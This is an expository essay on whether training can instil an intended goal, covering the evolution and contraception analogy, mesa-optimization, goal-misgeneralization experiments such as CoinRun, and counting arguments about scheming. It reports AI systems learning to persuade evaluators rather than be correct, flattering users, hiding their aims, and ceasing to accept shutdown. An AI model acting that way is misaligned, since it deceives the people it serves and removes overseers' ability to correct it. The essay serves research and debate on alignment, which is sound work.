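# Whether training can reliably instil a designer's goal when later situations cannot be foreseen

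## The question and the argument from evolution

Natural selection gave humans a desire for sex when sex regularly led to children. People now use contraceptives to have sex without having children, and few regard this as a malfunction. According to an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others have developed since 2007, designers of artificial intelligence are in roughly the same position as natural selection. They shape a system using the cases they have, but the system later meets cases they never thought of, where it may pursue something they did not intend. Whether the argument is right depends partly on biology and partly on how training works.

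### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. Training runs the network on an example, scores the output, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. These adjustments are usually calculated by gradient descent. A *learned system* is any system whose behaviour comes from adjusting parameters on examples or rewards in this way, rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

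In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the training of a general-purpose model into two stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model processes an immense amount of text and learns to predict each next fragment from what came before. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it will continue a text in whatever manner the text suggests, whether or not that is helpful.

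Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and developers reward some and penalise others. The reward may come from human ratings, or from an automatic check for tasks with checkable answers, such as many in mathematics and programming. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

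Developers do not enter a goal at any stage of training. They choose the text, the examples, the ratings and the checks, and the training procedure finds weights that score well on them. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit.

### What can go wrong

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, including in situations they have not thought of. The *training signal* is the set of examples, rewards or ratings used to adjust the system during training. The *learned goal* is the goal that best explains what the trained system does, whether or not anyone intended it. This term describes behaviour, so the system need not be conscious or have an objective written out in its weights. A *proxy* is something that accompanied the intended goal in past cases but may not in new ones. The *training distribution*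 is the range of situations in training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use. Most distribution shifts are harmless, such as when a child uses a chatbot trained mainly on adults' questions.

Suppose a woman trains her dog to fetch the morning newspaper from the front step. If she gives it a biscuit for any newspaper it brings, including the neighbours', it will soon bring her the neighbours' newspapers too. This is *misspecification*, in which the training signal rewards the wrong thing even on the training cases. She could discover the error by checking what she has rewarded.

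Now suppose she rewards the dog only for bringing her own paper, and does so correctly every time, but nothing else ever lies on the step during training. One morning the paper lands in the flower bed and somebody has dropped a glove on the step. The dog brings back the glove, because it has learned to fetch whatever is on the step. This is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation, even though the reward was correct in every training case. If the dog had instead searched the flower bed for the paper and failed to find it, the problem would have been incompetence, which more practice would probably cure. But more practice at fetching from the step would not teach the dog to leave the glove.

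Researchers have produced both kinds of goal failure in learned systems. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that showed misspecification: feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. They also cite a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a game-playing agent ran to the place where a coin had always been and ignored the coin.

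### The argument in five premises

1. Selection or training shapes a system only through the cases the system has met.
2. Several goals fit those cases, and the one the system acquires may be a proxy for the intended one.
3. Later situations, some of them created by the system's own abilities, separate the proxy from the intended goal.
4. Designers cannot list those situations in advance.
5. Nothing else that designers have makes up for that.

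Therefore designers cannot rely on training alone to instil the intended goal.

The third premise is stronger than the observation that the world changes. People themselves invented contraceptives, using their evolved intelligence, because contraceptives served their evolved desires. A system capable of reshaping its surroundings can likewise create situations its training never covered. The fourth premise rules out the obvious remedy of adding those situations to the training.

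The argument's scope depends on how widely one reads the fifth premise. On a narrow reading, it covers only other things that might make training succeed, such as better data, a better method or foresight. On a wide reading, it also denies that inspection, monitoring and later correction can help, which makes the argument about safety in general rather than training. The first four premises are also true of the newspaper dog, but its owner copes by taking the glove away and trying again the next day.

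### How the argument developed

The biological half of the argument came first, in two short essays that Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, distinguishes a thing's purpose from how it works. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose was only in the designer's mind. Taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they still prompt people to eat both now that both are cheap. The essay thus supplies the argument's first premise and an example of the third.

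*Thou Art Godshatter* added an explanation of why the motives were proxies. Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Early brains could not represent anything so abstract, so they produced reward signals for events that reliably accompanied it, such as eating and mating. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards.

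Yudkowsky's essay is an odd starting point for an argument about AI, because it mostly blames the stupidity of evolution. He wrote that a human engineer would have stated the aim explicitly and so avoided making a creature that invents condoms. Taken alone, that is a reason to worry less about AI. Applying the lesson to AI required an explanation of why its designers would lack the engineer's advantage.

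Deep learning supplies the explanation: if goals come out of gradient descent, nobody gets to declare them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worked this out for one kind of learned system, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Such a system searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Write B for the objective that training uses to score the system, and M for the objective inside the system. Training picks the weights θ, and the system, given those weights, picks a policy π, which is a rule for acting:

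θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

Here E stands for the expected score, and argmax for the choice that makes it highest. M affects the first expression only through the behaviour it produces. Training scores the system's behaviour, not its objective, so any M that produces high-scoring behaviour on the training cases will pass. In their toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

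The paper also gave the field two terms that are still in use. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the system's own objective to the training objective. Failures of the two correspond only roughly to misspecification and goal misgeneralization, because inner alignment presupposes an internal search, and the dog with the glove can go wrong without one. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces such a search are very poorly understood. They use evolution to illustrate their concepts, but say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

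They had also written that a system's capabilities *might* generalize to new situations while its objective does not. In 2022 Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that this will happen by default. He reasoned that systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from many different training tasks, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, so their skills tend to converge. He called the purpose those skills are used for a free parameter, and argued that nothing comparable pushes it towards the designers' preferences.

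Soares imagines a developer who trains a system across many games and simulations until it follows instructions in English, lets its operators shut it down and answers moral questions correctly. Then the system becomes able to work well far outside its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Its skills carry over, but its acceptance of shutdown does not. If this asymmetry is real, it is the best support for the third premise, because it explains why the system would remain competent while failing to do what its designer intended. But Soares says that at the crucial step he is summarising his view, not arguing for it. He also grants that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust the training. That concession bears on the fifth premise. He left most of his answer to it for a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard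 bits of the alignment challenge*, which goes through research proposals one by one.

Yudkowsky and Soares combined these ideas for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The online *Resources for Chapter 4* extend the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of these supplements, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, fills the gap left by the 2007 essay. It argues that developers of modern AI act like natural selection rather than like an engineer, because they reinforce whatever produces the behaviour they want without knowing the mechanism behind it.

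The same supplement applies the second premise to language models. The training data fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you are helpful" equally well, and the authors take chatbots' flattery of users as a sign that the models have learned something closer to the latter. But they also say that training often reinforced flattery directly. To that extent, the signal was wrong even on the training cases, so the flattery is evidence of misspecification and only weak evidence of what happens when the signal is right and the situation is new.

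A second supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, expands on the third premise. It predicts that if AI systems come to care about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness, they will eventually invent friendliness's equivalent of birth control. The gap between proxy and goal would then grow as the system became more powerful. A reply to the book, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, gives the example of replacing people with happy-looking puppets, but calls the analogy weak because most people still want children. Another reply, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, accepts that a comparison with biology is useful but argues that the book picked the wrong one, since a breeder, unlike nature, chooses what to select for.

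### Three strengths of the conclusion

To say that designers cannot rely on training alone could mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest reading is that success is not guaranteed. The first two premises are nearly enough to support this, together with one clear case in which selection or training produced something that pursues a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues claim about this much for evolution when they call it "to some extent, an existence proof". This result is useful, but engineers build most things without guarantees.

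On a middle reading, failure is likely enough that designers need other safeguards. The probability that justifies them depends on the harm. A one-in-fifty chance of failure is negligible if the result is a trivial mistake, but intolerable if it is a disaster in a system that runs a power grid. Supporting this reading requires some idea of how often learned goals go astray and under what conditions, which a single episode in the history of life cannot provide. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues survey apply this reasoning to the most severe case, the permanent loss of human control over AI. They think it is likely enough to merit attention given how grave it would be, while others find it implausible.

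The strongest reading is that failure is nearly certain. The premises support this only if few of the goals that fit the training cases also hold up in new situations, and if nothing designers do changes the odds much. Soares's position is close to this reading. He told the writer Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. That claim is about more than training, since it also assumes that a system with the wrong goals would defeat every attempt to stop it.

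Soares cannot fall back on the weaker readings if the strong one fails, because his case depends on a high probability of failure. In 2022 he called the search for provable guarantees silly, said he would count an AI as safe if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%, and disowned the argument that the stakes are so high that even a tiny probability justifies the work. A Lawfare reviewer judged the book's central thesis unproven and listed the difficulty of alignment first among three questions it left unsettled.

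## What contraception shows about natural selection and human motives

Suppose a gene variant makes a crying infant slightly harder to ignore, and parents who carry it raise an average of 2.1 children to adulthood while other parents raise 2.0. Ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% each generation. If the two groups start out equal, carriers outnumber non-carriers by about 130 to 1 after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave.

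In this example, natural selection spread discomfort at the sound of crying. The parents did not have to know that soothing infants leads to more descendants, and knowing it would have given them no further reproductive advantage. Hunger, lust and the wish for other people's respect presumably spread in much the same way.

### Drives fitted to past conditions

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) builds this history into its definition of an adaptation. An adaptation is a set of traits that develops reliably in each generation. Its genetic basis spread because, in a recurring environment, those traits helped individuals or their relatives reproduce more than the available alternatives did. The environment here is a statistical composite of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often they met each one and how much it mattered to reproduction, rather than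 a place such as the African savannah. This composite is close to a training distribution.

Selection works "without foreknowledge" of later conditions. It spreads a genetic variant because the variant has already helped its carriers reproduce. A variant that would help only where condoms exist has no advantage before they are invented, even if that is only a few generations away.

Tooby and Cosmides argue against biologists who treat animals and people as striving to maximize fitness in their present circumstances. They call this approach the adaptiveness program, a label borrowed from the anthropologist Donald Symons. Robin Dunbar, for instance, suggested in 1988 that a species' varied social behaviour might all follow from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Tooby and Cosmides reply that this confuses the evolutionary process with the psychology it produced.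 Like Symons, they explain present behaviour by past conditions, so that when a behaviour still promotes fitness, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past.

Incest avoidance may show how an evolved mechanism can give the wrong result in a new environment. Among ancestral foragers, growing up together was a reliable sign of kinship, and people seem to have evolved a mechanism that reduces sexual interest in those they were close to as children. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and reportedly showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. On this account, the mechanism was working normally, but growing up together no longer indicated kinship. However, Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed sixty people who had grown up this way and found little outright aversion and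 some attraction. The kibbutz case therefore illustrates the reasoning but does not prove it.

By the same reasoning, a desire for sex could largely replace a desire for offspring, because either desire produced babies about as reliably as long as intercourse regularly led to pregnancy. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky adds that even a creature that wanted to maximize its fitness would have done badly at it until recently, because biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last century.

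Human infants die without years of care, so selection favoured people who wanted children and looked after them, not only people who wanted sex. Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, lists the desire for sex, the desire to have children and the desire to protect them separately. The popular version of the contraception example mentions only the first. But a condom does not weaken a couple's wish for a child, and couples who want one can stop using it.

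### What people do with the choice

The United Nations' *World Family Planning 2022* counts 874 million women using modern contraceptives in 2021 and another 92 million using traditional methods. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly what a population with low mortality needs to replace itself.

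These figures are not evidence against the view that selection shaped human desires. Cosmides and Tooby say that measuring reproductive success in modern environments does not test evolutionary hypotheses, and on their account a drive that was well adapted to past conditions can easily fail to promote reproduction in new ones. The figures also do not show that modern contraceptives caused the fall in births, and the history of France suggests that births can fall without them. Henry and Blayo (1975), in *La population de la France de 1740 à 1860*, used parish and civil registers to reconstruct the country's birth rate. It fell from about 40 births a year per thousand people in the mid-eighteenth century to under 30 in the mid-nineteenth, about a century before the contraceptive pill. Historians think that couples relied mainly on withdrawal, which required a reason to want fewer children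 and some knowledge of how conception happens, but no device.

Foragers could also avoid raising a child by killing it. Sotala quotes figures from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of child-rearing across cultures. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births that one pair of fieldworkers recorded ended in infanticide. Parents could also have let children die through neglect, so those who raised them must have had some motive beyond the desire for sex. Sotala concludes that people could have sex without ending up with surviving children long before modern contraception.

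The forager evidence shows that people have long controlled the size of their families, but not that they gave up descendants to do so. Infanticide is a poor comparison for contraception because the mother has already gone through a pregnancy, with its risks and the food and time it takes. And a woman who must carry her children from camp to camp may lose two infants if she tries to keep both, so abandoning one could leave her with more surviving children.

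In Sweden, at least, having a small family seems to have reduced people's evolutionary fitness. In *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested whether parents who have fewer children and invest more in each end up with more grandchildren. They followed more than 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. Those who had small families had more prosperous descendants but fewer of them, and later generations did not make up the difference.

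In many traditional societies, men of high status father more children. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies*, found no such link among the French-Canadian men he surveyed. But when he estimated how many conceptions each man's sex life would have produced without contraception, status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation. The estimates relied on the men's own reports, and high-status men may exaggerate more, so the figure may be too high. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if men pursue status and sex as they always did while contraception and monogamy prevent the extra children.

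Most men never donate sperm, and this is the behaviour hardest to reconcile with a wish for maximum fitness. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight observes that a man who wanted to leave as many copies of his genes as possible should give up friends and career and devote himself to donating sperm. One Dutch donor may have a thousand biological children. Few men have tried to do the same, although the method is cheap, safe and widely known.

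Selection is still going on. If people who want large families pass that wish on, whether through genes or upbringing, their descendants will make up a growing share of the population. Collins and Page (2019), in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*, added heritable fertility to the UN's projections. In their model, fertility rose again in countries that had completed the move to small families. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in Fertility Across Generations*, modelled family size as learned from parents and the wider culture. Fertility rose in their model too, unless new low-fertility lifestyles kept arriving quickly enough.

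Nobody knows how quickly such lifestyles will arrive, so the two models don't settle how fertility will change. They do show that correction by selection would happen through other people's descendants gradually replacing those who prefer small families, rather than through anyone changing their mind.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The usual argument begins by saying that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. Sotala thinks that this misdescribes the process. He imagines keeping a hundred moths and breeding them to be pale. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, and at the start there are 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. He breeds from all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each of these moths contributes a hundred copies to the next generation. That makes 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones:

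fitness of the pale variant = 5,400 / 120 = 45

fitness of the dark variant = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

Sotala was breeding his moths for paleness, and the two numbers measure how strongly he favoured it, so it would be odd to say that he was breeding them for fitness. The paper *concepts of fitness and selection* supports him on this point. It distinguishes four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can measure the intensity of selection.

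In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became more common because birds found them harder to see. When the air cleared, the pale ones recovered. Some bacteria gain an advantage by making both a toxin and its antidote. Once their vulnerable rivals are dead, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote spread. With the toxin gone, the antidote is wasteful too, and bacteria that make neither spread. Toxin-makers then have the advantage again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks can shade out their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, the forest bears less fruit than the bushes did.

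Sotala argues that natural selection favoured people who wanted sex, children, status and many other things, with the balance depending on circumstances. He therefore denies that selection set a single goal that humans failed to adopt. People still want the things selection favoured, he argues, citing a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. He thinks that if the comparison with AI shows anything, it is that a system whose trainers consistently reward one thing should keep pursuing it more reliably than people have kept pursuing their mix of goals.

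A commenter called leogao accepts most of Sotala's facts but rejects the conclusion. When a breeder prefers pale moths, his preference explains why they reproduce. In the wild, a colour spreads only when it helps moths survive and reproduce. The traits that spread vary, but they always spread for this reason, so reproduction is a better candidate for the target than any particular colour. leogao adds that the claim is only that people kept their old desires while the effects of acting on them changed, not that they acquired strange new ones.

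leogao seems to be right about the moths, but the argument from evolution can do without the word "fitness" altogether. On Sotala's own description, selection favoured desires for sex and status at a time when acting on them led to surviving children. The desires have lasted, and acting on them now leads to fewer children. Someone who wanted only to instil a desire could take heart from this. Someone who wanted what the desire used to bring about could not, and designers of AI usually care about what their systems bring about.

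Sotala later distinguished two versions of the argument. He accepts that a goal that worked in one setting may produce different results when the setting changes enough. He rejects the further claim that human history gives strong reason to expect behaviour to depart unrecognizably from the intended goal. This distinction seems right, since the evidence on fertility supports the first claim but gives little support to the second.

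### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the example supports the opposite conclusion. He says that evolution's goal, if it has anything like one, is something like maximizing the number of copies of a species' genes, and that by this measure humans outdo a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. The UN put the human population at 8.2 billion in 2024.

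Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly made animals stop reproducing, archaeologists would find the remains of other clever species that built cities and then died out. They have found none. He accepts that people would not be here to observe the failure if their own lineage had died out, but thinks that other failures would have left traces. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because we would also expect no ruins if hardly any other species had become clever enough to build a city.

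The commenter TekhneMakre replied that Cannell has the wrong measure. Selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread to everyone, even if each copy slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species and the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it helped the species. By the relative measure, most people do badly, since they could easily have more children.

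Cannell calls this a quibble. He says humans are not an evolutionary failure on any reasonable definition, and that it does not matter that many individuals leave no offspring. Selection works by trying many variations, most of which fail, and in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever breed. He thinks the proper comparison is with the species as a whole.

The two continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where TekhneMakre proposed that population growth was a side effect. People developed technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them has so far meant more copies of human DNA. TekhneMakre held that people show what they want by what they do when they no longer need to do anything else first. Cannell had already objected that predictions of a decline cannot count as evidence that one is coming.

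By the end, TekhneMakre had changed his position but had not adopted Cannell's. He now doubted that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes that it acts to maximize, and therefore that people could be misaligned with it. But he still thought the case was instructive, because a process that selected strongly for one thing had produced creatures that were trying to do something else.

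Cannell's point about numbers deserves more weight than TekhneMakre gives it. The population grew so large mainly because fewer people died young. Farming, sanitation and medicine kept children alive, and parents badly wanted them to live. Human ability therefore served reproduction very well where people wanted the same things that helped them reproduce. Human desires and reproductive success diverge over how many children to have, and the UN's 2024 projection has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. That is far from extinction, so this case does not show that a gap between proxy and goal ends in disaster.

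### Would anyone choose fitness?

Soares answered earlier critics in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), where he separates two claims. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally maximize their genetic fitness but regularly trade it for other things. He regards it as clear, but more open to argument, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness.

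Soares supports the claim about people with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a woman's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that finds safe, fertile places more efficiently. If losing her taste for beauty would make her less attractive to partners, the offer also compensates for that exactly. A fitness maximizer would accept. In another, she could die now and leave her atoms to a being that would spend its existence multiplying her genes. Most people would find this abhorrent. Soares also asks whether parents whose children moved from biological bodies to computer hardware would think that nearly everything of value had been lost with their genomes. He expects that the parents would still love their children.

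These cases are fanciful, but they separate things that have always gone together in practice, such as having a child and having a child with one's genes. They are persuasive evidence that people do not pursue fitness as such. Cannell mostly agrees, at least about the mechanism. He argues that a brain running on about 20 watts could never maximize fitness by explicit calculation, and that a collection of indirect drives was the better design. But he thinks some individuals come close to pursuing fitness, such as men who donate sperm for little or no pay, sometimes illegally.

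Soares's claim about AI also depends on the prediction that the gap between proxy and goal widens as power grows. People do not yet have anything like the power he has in mind, so the human case cannot show how far they would drift from the goal if they did.

Much of the disagreement is about what "evolution's goal" means. If the goal is for genes to outcompete their rivals, most people neglect it. If the goal is a large population, humans have done very well. If the goal is for people to have the desires that selection favoured, they still have them. No discovery about birth rates could show that one of these is the real goal, because evolution is not an agent and has no intentions. Biologists and demographers can make progress on narrower questions, such as whether small families reduce the number of later descendants, how widely people limited births in the past, and whether fertility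 will recover.

### What the case adds to the argument

Selection shapes a system only through the cases the system has met. This premise does not depend on whether contraception counts as a failure of evolution, a success or neither. Human desires reflect what acting on them did for people's ancestors. Contraception could not influence which desires spread until people were using it, and it has had only a few generations to do so since then.

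Contraception gives more qualified support to the premise that later situations separate the proxy from the goal. dynomight distinguishes how well selection divided reproduction into separate drives from how firmly people hold to those drives. He scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven of them, from avoiding hunger to raising children, and the average is 8.2 out of 10. He says he made up the scores, but his conclusion is plausible. He thinks people hold to the drives quite well and that the weakness lies in the division, which left room for contraception and gave nobody an urge to donate sperm. The separation is still only partial, since some people freeze their eggs or go through years of fertility treatment to have a child. dynomight also suspects that birth rates would be even lower if parents did not raise their children to value having families, and he points out that an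 artificial system might have nothing comparable to keep it on course.

The example gives stronger support to the other part of the third premise, that a system's own abilities can create the troublesome situations. Contraception, rather than a change in climate or food supply, separated sex from births, and dynomight attributes the failure largely to people's ability to think and plan.

Yudkowsky has described the break as coming late in human history, in one fast burst of technology that included contraception. The use of withdrawal by French villagers suggests that the break began earlier and more gradually, and that knowledge mattered more than equipment. On either account, longer selection under the old conditions would not have prepared human desires for birth control, because nobody could practise it until people were clever enough to understand what they were avoiding.

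## Why the training cases leave the learned goal open

A program can reproduce every choice it has seen and still get its user's wishes badly wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy example in which Alice wants a program to book her flights. She hates stopovers, dislikes flying at night and would rather pay less, but she tells the program none of this. She only shows it two lists of flights and the flight she chose from each.

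The program gives each flight a score. It multiplies the price, the number of stops and a 1 or 0 for flying at night by three weights, then adds up the results. The weights that describe Alice are −1, −5 and −3. The program searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. On the first list, the scores come out like this:

| Flight | Alice's weights | The program's weights |
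|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, at night | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, at night | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, by day | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Alice chose the non-stop flight, and both sets of weights rank it first. They also agree on the second list. But the program's weights favour high prices and night departures, so if it has to choose between a cheap non-stop flight by day and an expensive one at night, it will book the expensive one. Alice's choices did rule out some weights. For example, weights that favoured low prices and ignored stops would have picked the second flight. But a large fraction of the possible weights still fit her choices.

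### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In the strictest form of *underdetermination*, two reward functions (rules for scoring behaviour) rank all behaviours in the same order in every training situation, but in a different order in some other situation. If designers train a system only on those rankings, no amount of training data will show which function they intend.

Alice's program went wrong under a looser condition, in which her weights and the program's only had to rank the same flight first. Her weights ranked the cheap flight with a stop second and the program's ranked it last, but training didn't expose this difference because it never included her second choice.

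Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, build their definitions on this looser condition. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both under all the conditions that training covers. Two objectives diverge substantially if, under some other conditions, every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it does as well as possible on the training objective during training, but in new conditions does very badly on that objective and as well as possible on a different one. Requiring success on a different objective excludes agents that simply break down.

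They derive a short impossibility result from these definitions. If a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent one, then the method might produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. This follows because an agent pursuing the other objective also performs optimally in training, so the method might produce that agent.

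The result establishes that correct feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee the intended goal unless something else about the training method narrows the choice of agent. It gives no probabilities, and it covers only methods that are indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. It is far from obvious that gradient descent is one of these methods.

Even labels without errors can leave the learned goal ambiguous. For example, a company might train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training code. A model that predicts whether code is correct and a model that predicts what the engineer would say will get identical scores in training. They will give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

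More labels from the same engineer will not fix this. The two goals differ only on code that the engineer gets wrong, and there the label would reward the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that every sufficiently capable model ends up imitating an evaluator whose mistakes it can learn to predict. The model may learn to imitate the engineer even if all the labels are correct. Errors in the labels would be misspecification, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can suffer from misspecification and goal misgeneralization together. The company needs some other way of knowing the right answer, such as planting the faults itself.

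### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Taking the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

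The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. The reward was correct throughout, but it could not distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end of the level":

| Where the coin is | What the agent does | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "reach the end" |
|---|---|---|---|
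| At the end, as in training | Runs to the end | 10 | 10 |
| At the end, as in training | Gets stuck halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway along | Takes the coin | 10 | 0 |
| Halfway along | Jumps over the coin and runs to the end | 0 | 10 |

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Raw success rates overstate how well the agent pursued the coin, because a character running to the right often bumps into it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same amount of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In a cleaner test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had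 not been looking for the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random positions in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it wherever it was. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find it anywhere in the level.

"Reach the end of the level" was also only a guess about what the agent had learned. There was always a wall at the end, so the agent may have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. However, the system's critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two parts had learned different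 proxies from the same levels and rewards.

Someone who wants an agent to fail can easily keep a coin in one place. Shah and colleagues describe a more telling case, which they found in a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it sometimes had a partner, a bot that knew the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

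Shah and colleagues then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it could observe the penalties, but following the partner had never been a mistake in training.

The agent in this case did worse than chance because it was good at following. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less harm.

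The same problem affects systems that only make predictions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but could behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of the retina from a new type of camera. The researchers call this underspecification. Test scores alone would have given a developer no reason to choose one model over another.

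### Why counting the goals is not enough

Even if a great many goals fit the training data and only one is intended, it does not follow that the system will almost certainly acquire a wrong one. *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form of this reasoning, on which drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys should lead us to expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. Training could provide such a reason, because it does not select goals at random.

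A training method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data and not others. This bias is central to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's objection to a report by Joe Carlsmith on scheming, which they make in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A scheming AI hides its real aims until it can act on them. The counting argument they dispute concludes that schemers are more likely because a schemer could have almost any goal, while a system that does not scheme must have a benign one.

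Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot work. A large network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which give nonsense on new examples. If we judged by counting these ways, we would expect networks only to memorize their examples. In practice they usually do well on new examples of the same kind, so the count must be a poor guide to what training produces.

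A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thinks these arguments go wrong by counting functions instead of settings of the network's weights. Suppose a network is trained on points that lie on a straight line. The line is one function, while countless others match those points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a huge number of weight settings implement the line, and they may well outnumber the settings that memorize the points. Counting could therefore still be a valid method, but applying it to goals requires knowing how many weight settings produce each goal, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

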